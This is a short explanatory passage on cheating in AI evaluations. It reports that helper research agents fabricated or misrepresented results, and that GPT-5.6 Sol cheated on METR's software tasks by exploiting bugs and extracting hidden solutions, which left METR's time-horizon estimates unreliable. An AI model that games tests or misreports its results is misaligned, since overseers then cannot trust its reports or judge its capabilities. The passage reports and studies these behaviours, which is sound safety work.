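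Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by their research agents, which tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The agents had been told to double-check and had no numerical score to exploit. Two projects are too few to show that open-ended research makes agents more honest, but cheating rates clearly vary with the task as well as the model.

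Cheating also makes it harder to find out how capable a model is. METR tries to measure how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more than any other publicly tested model, by exploiting bugs and extracting hidden solutions. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted those attempts, and METR considers none of the values reliable. A plan that relies on small steps from one generation of AI to the next needs a more reliable measurement, because people have to know how large each step is before they take it.
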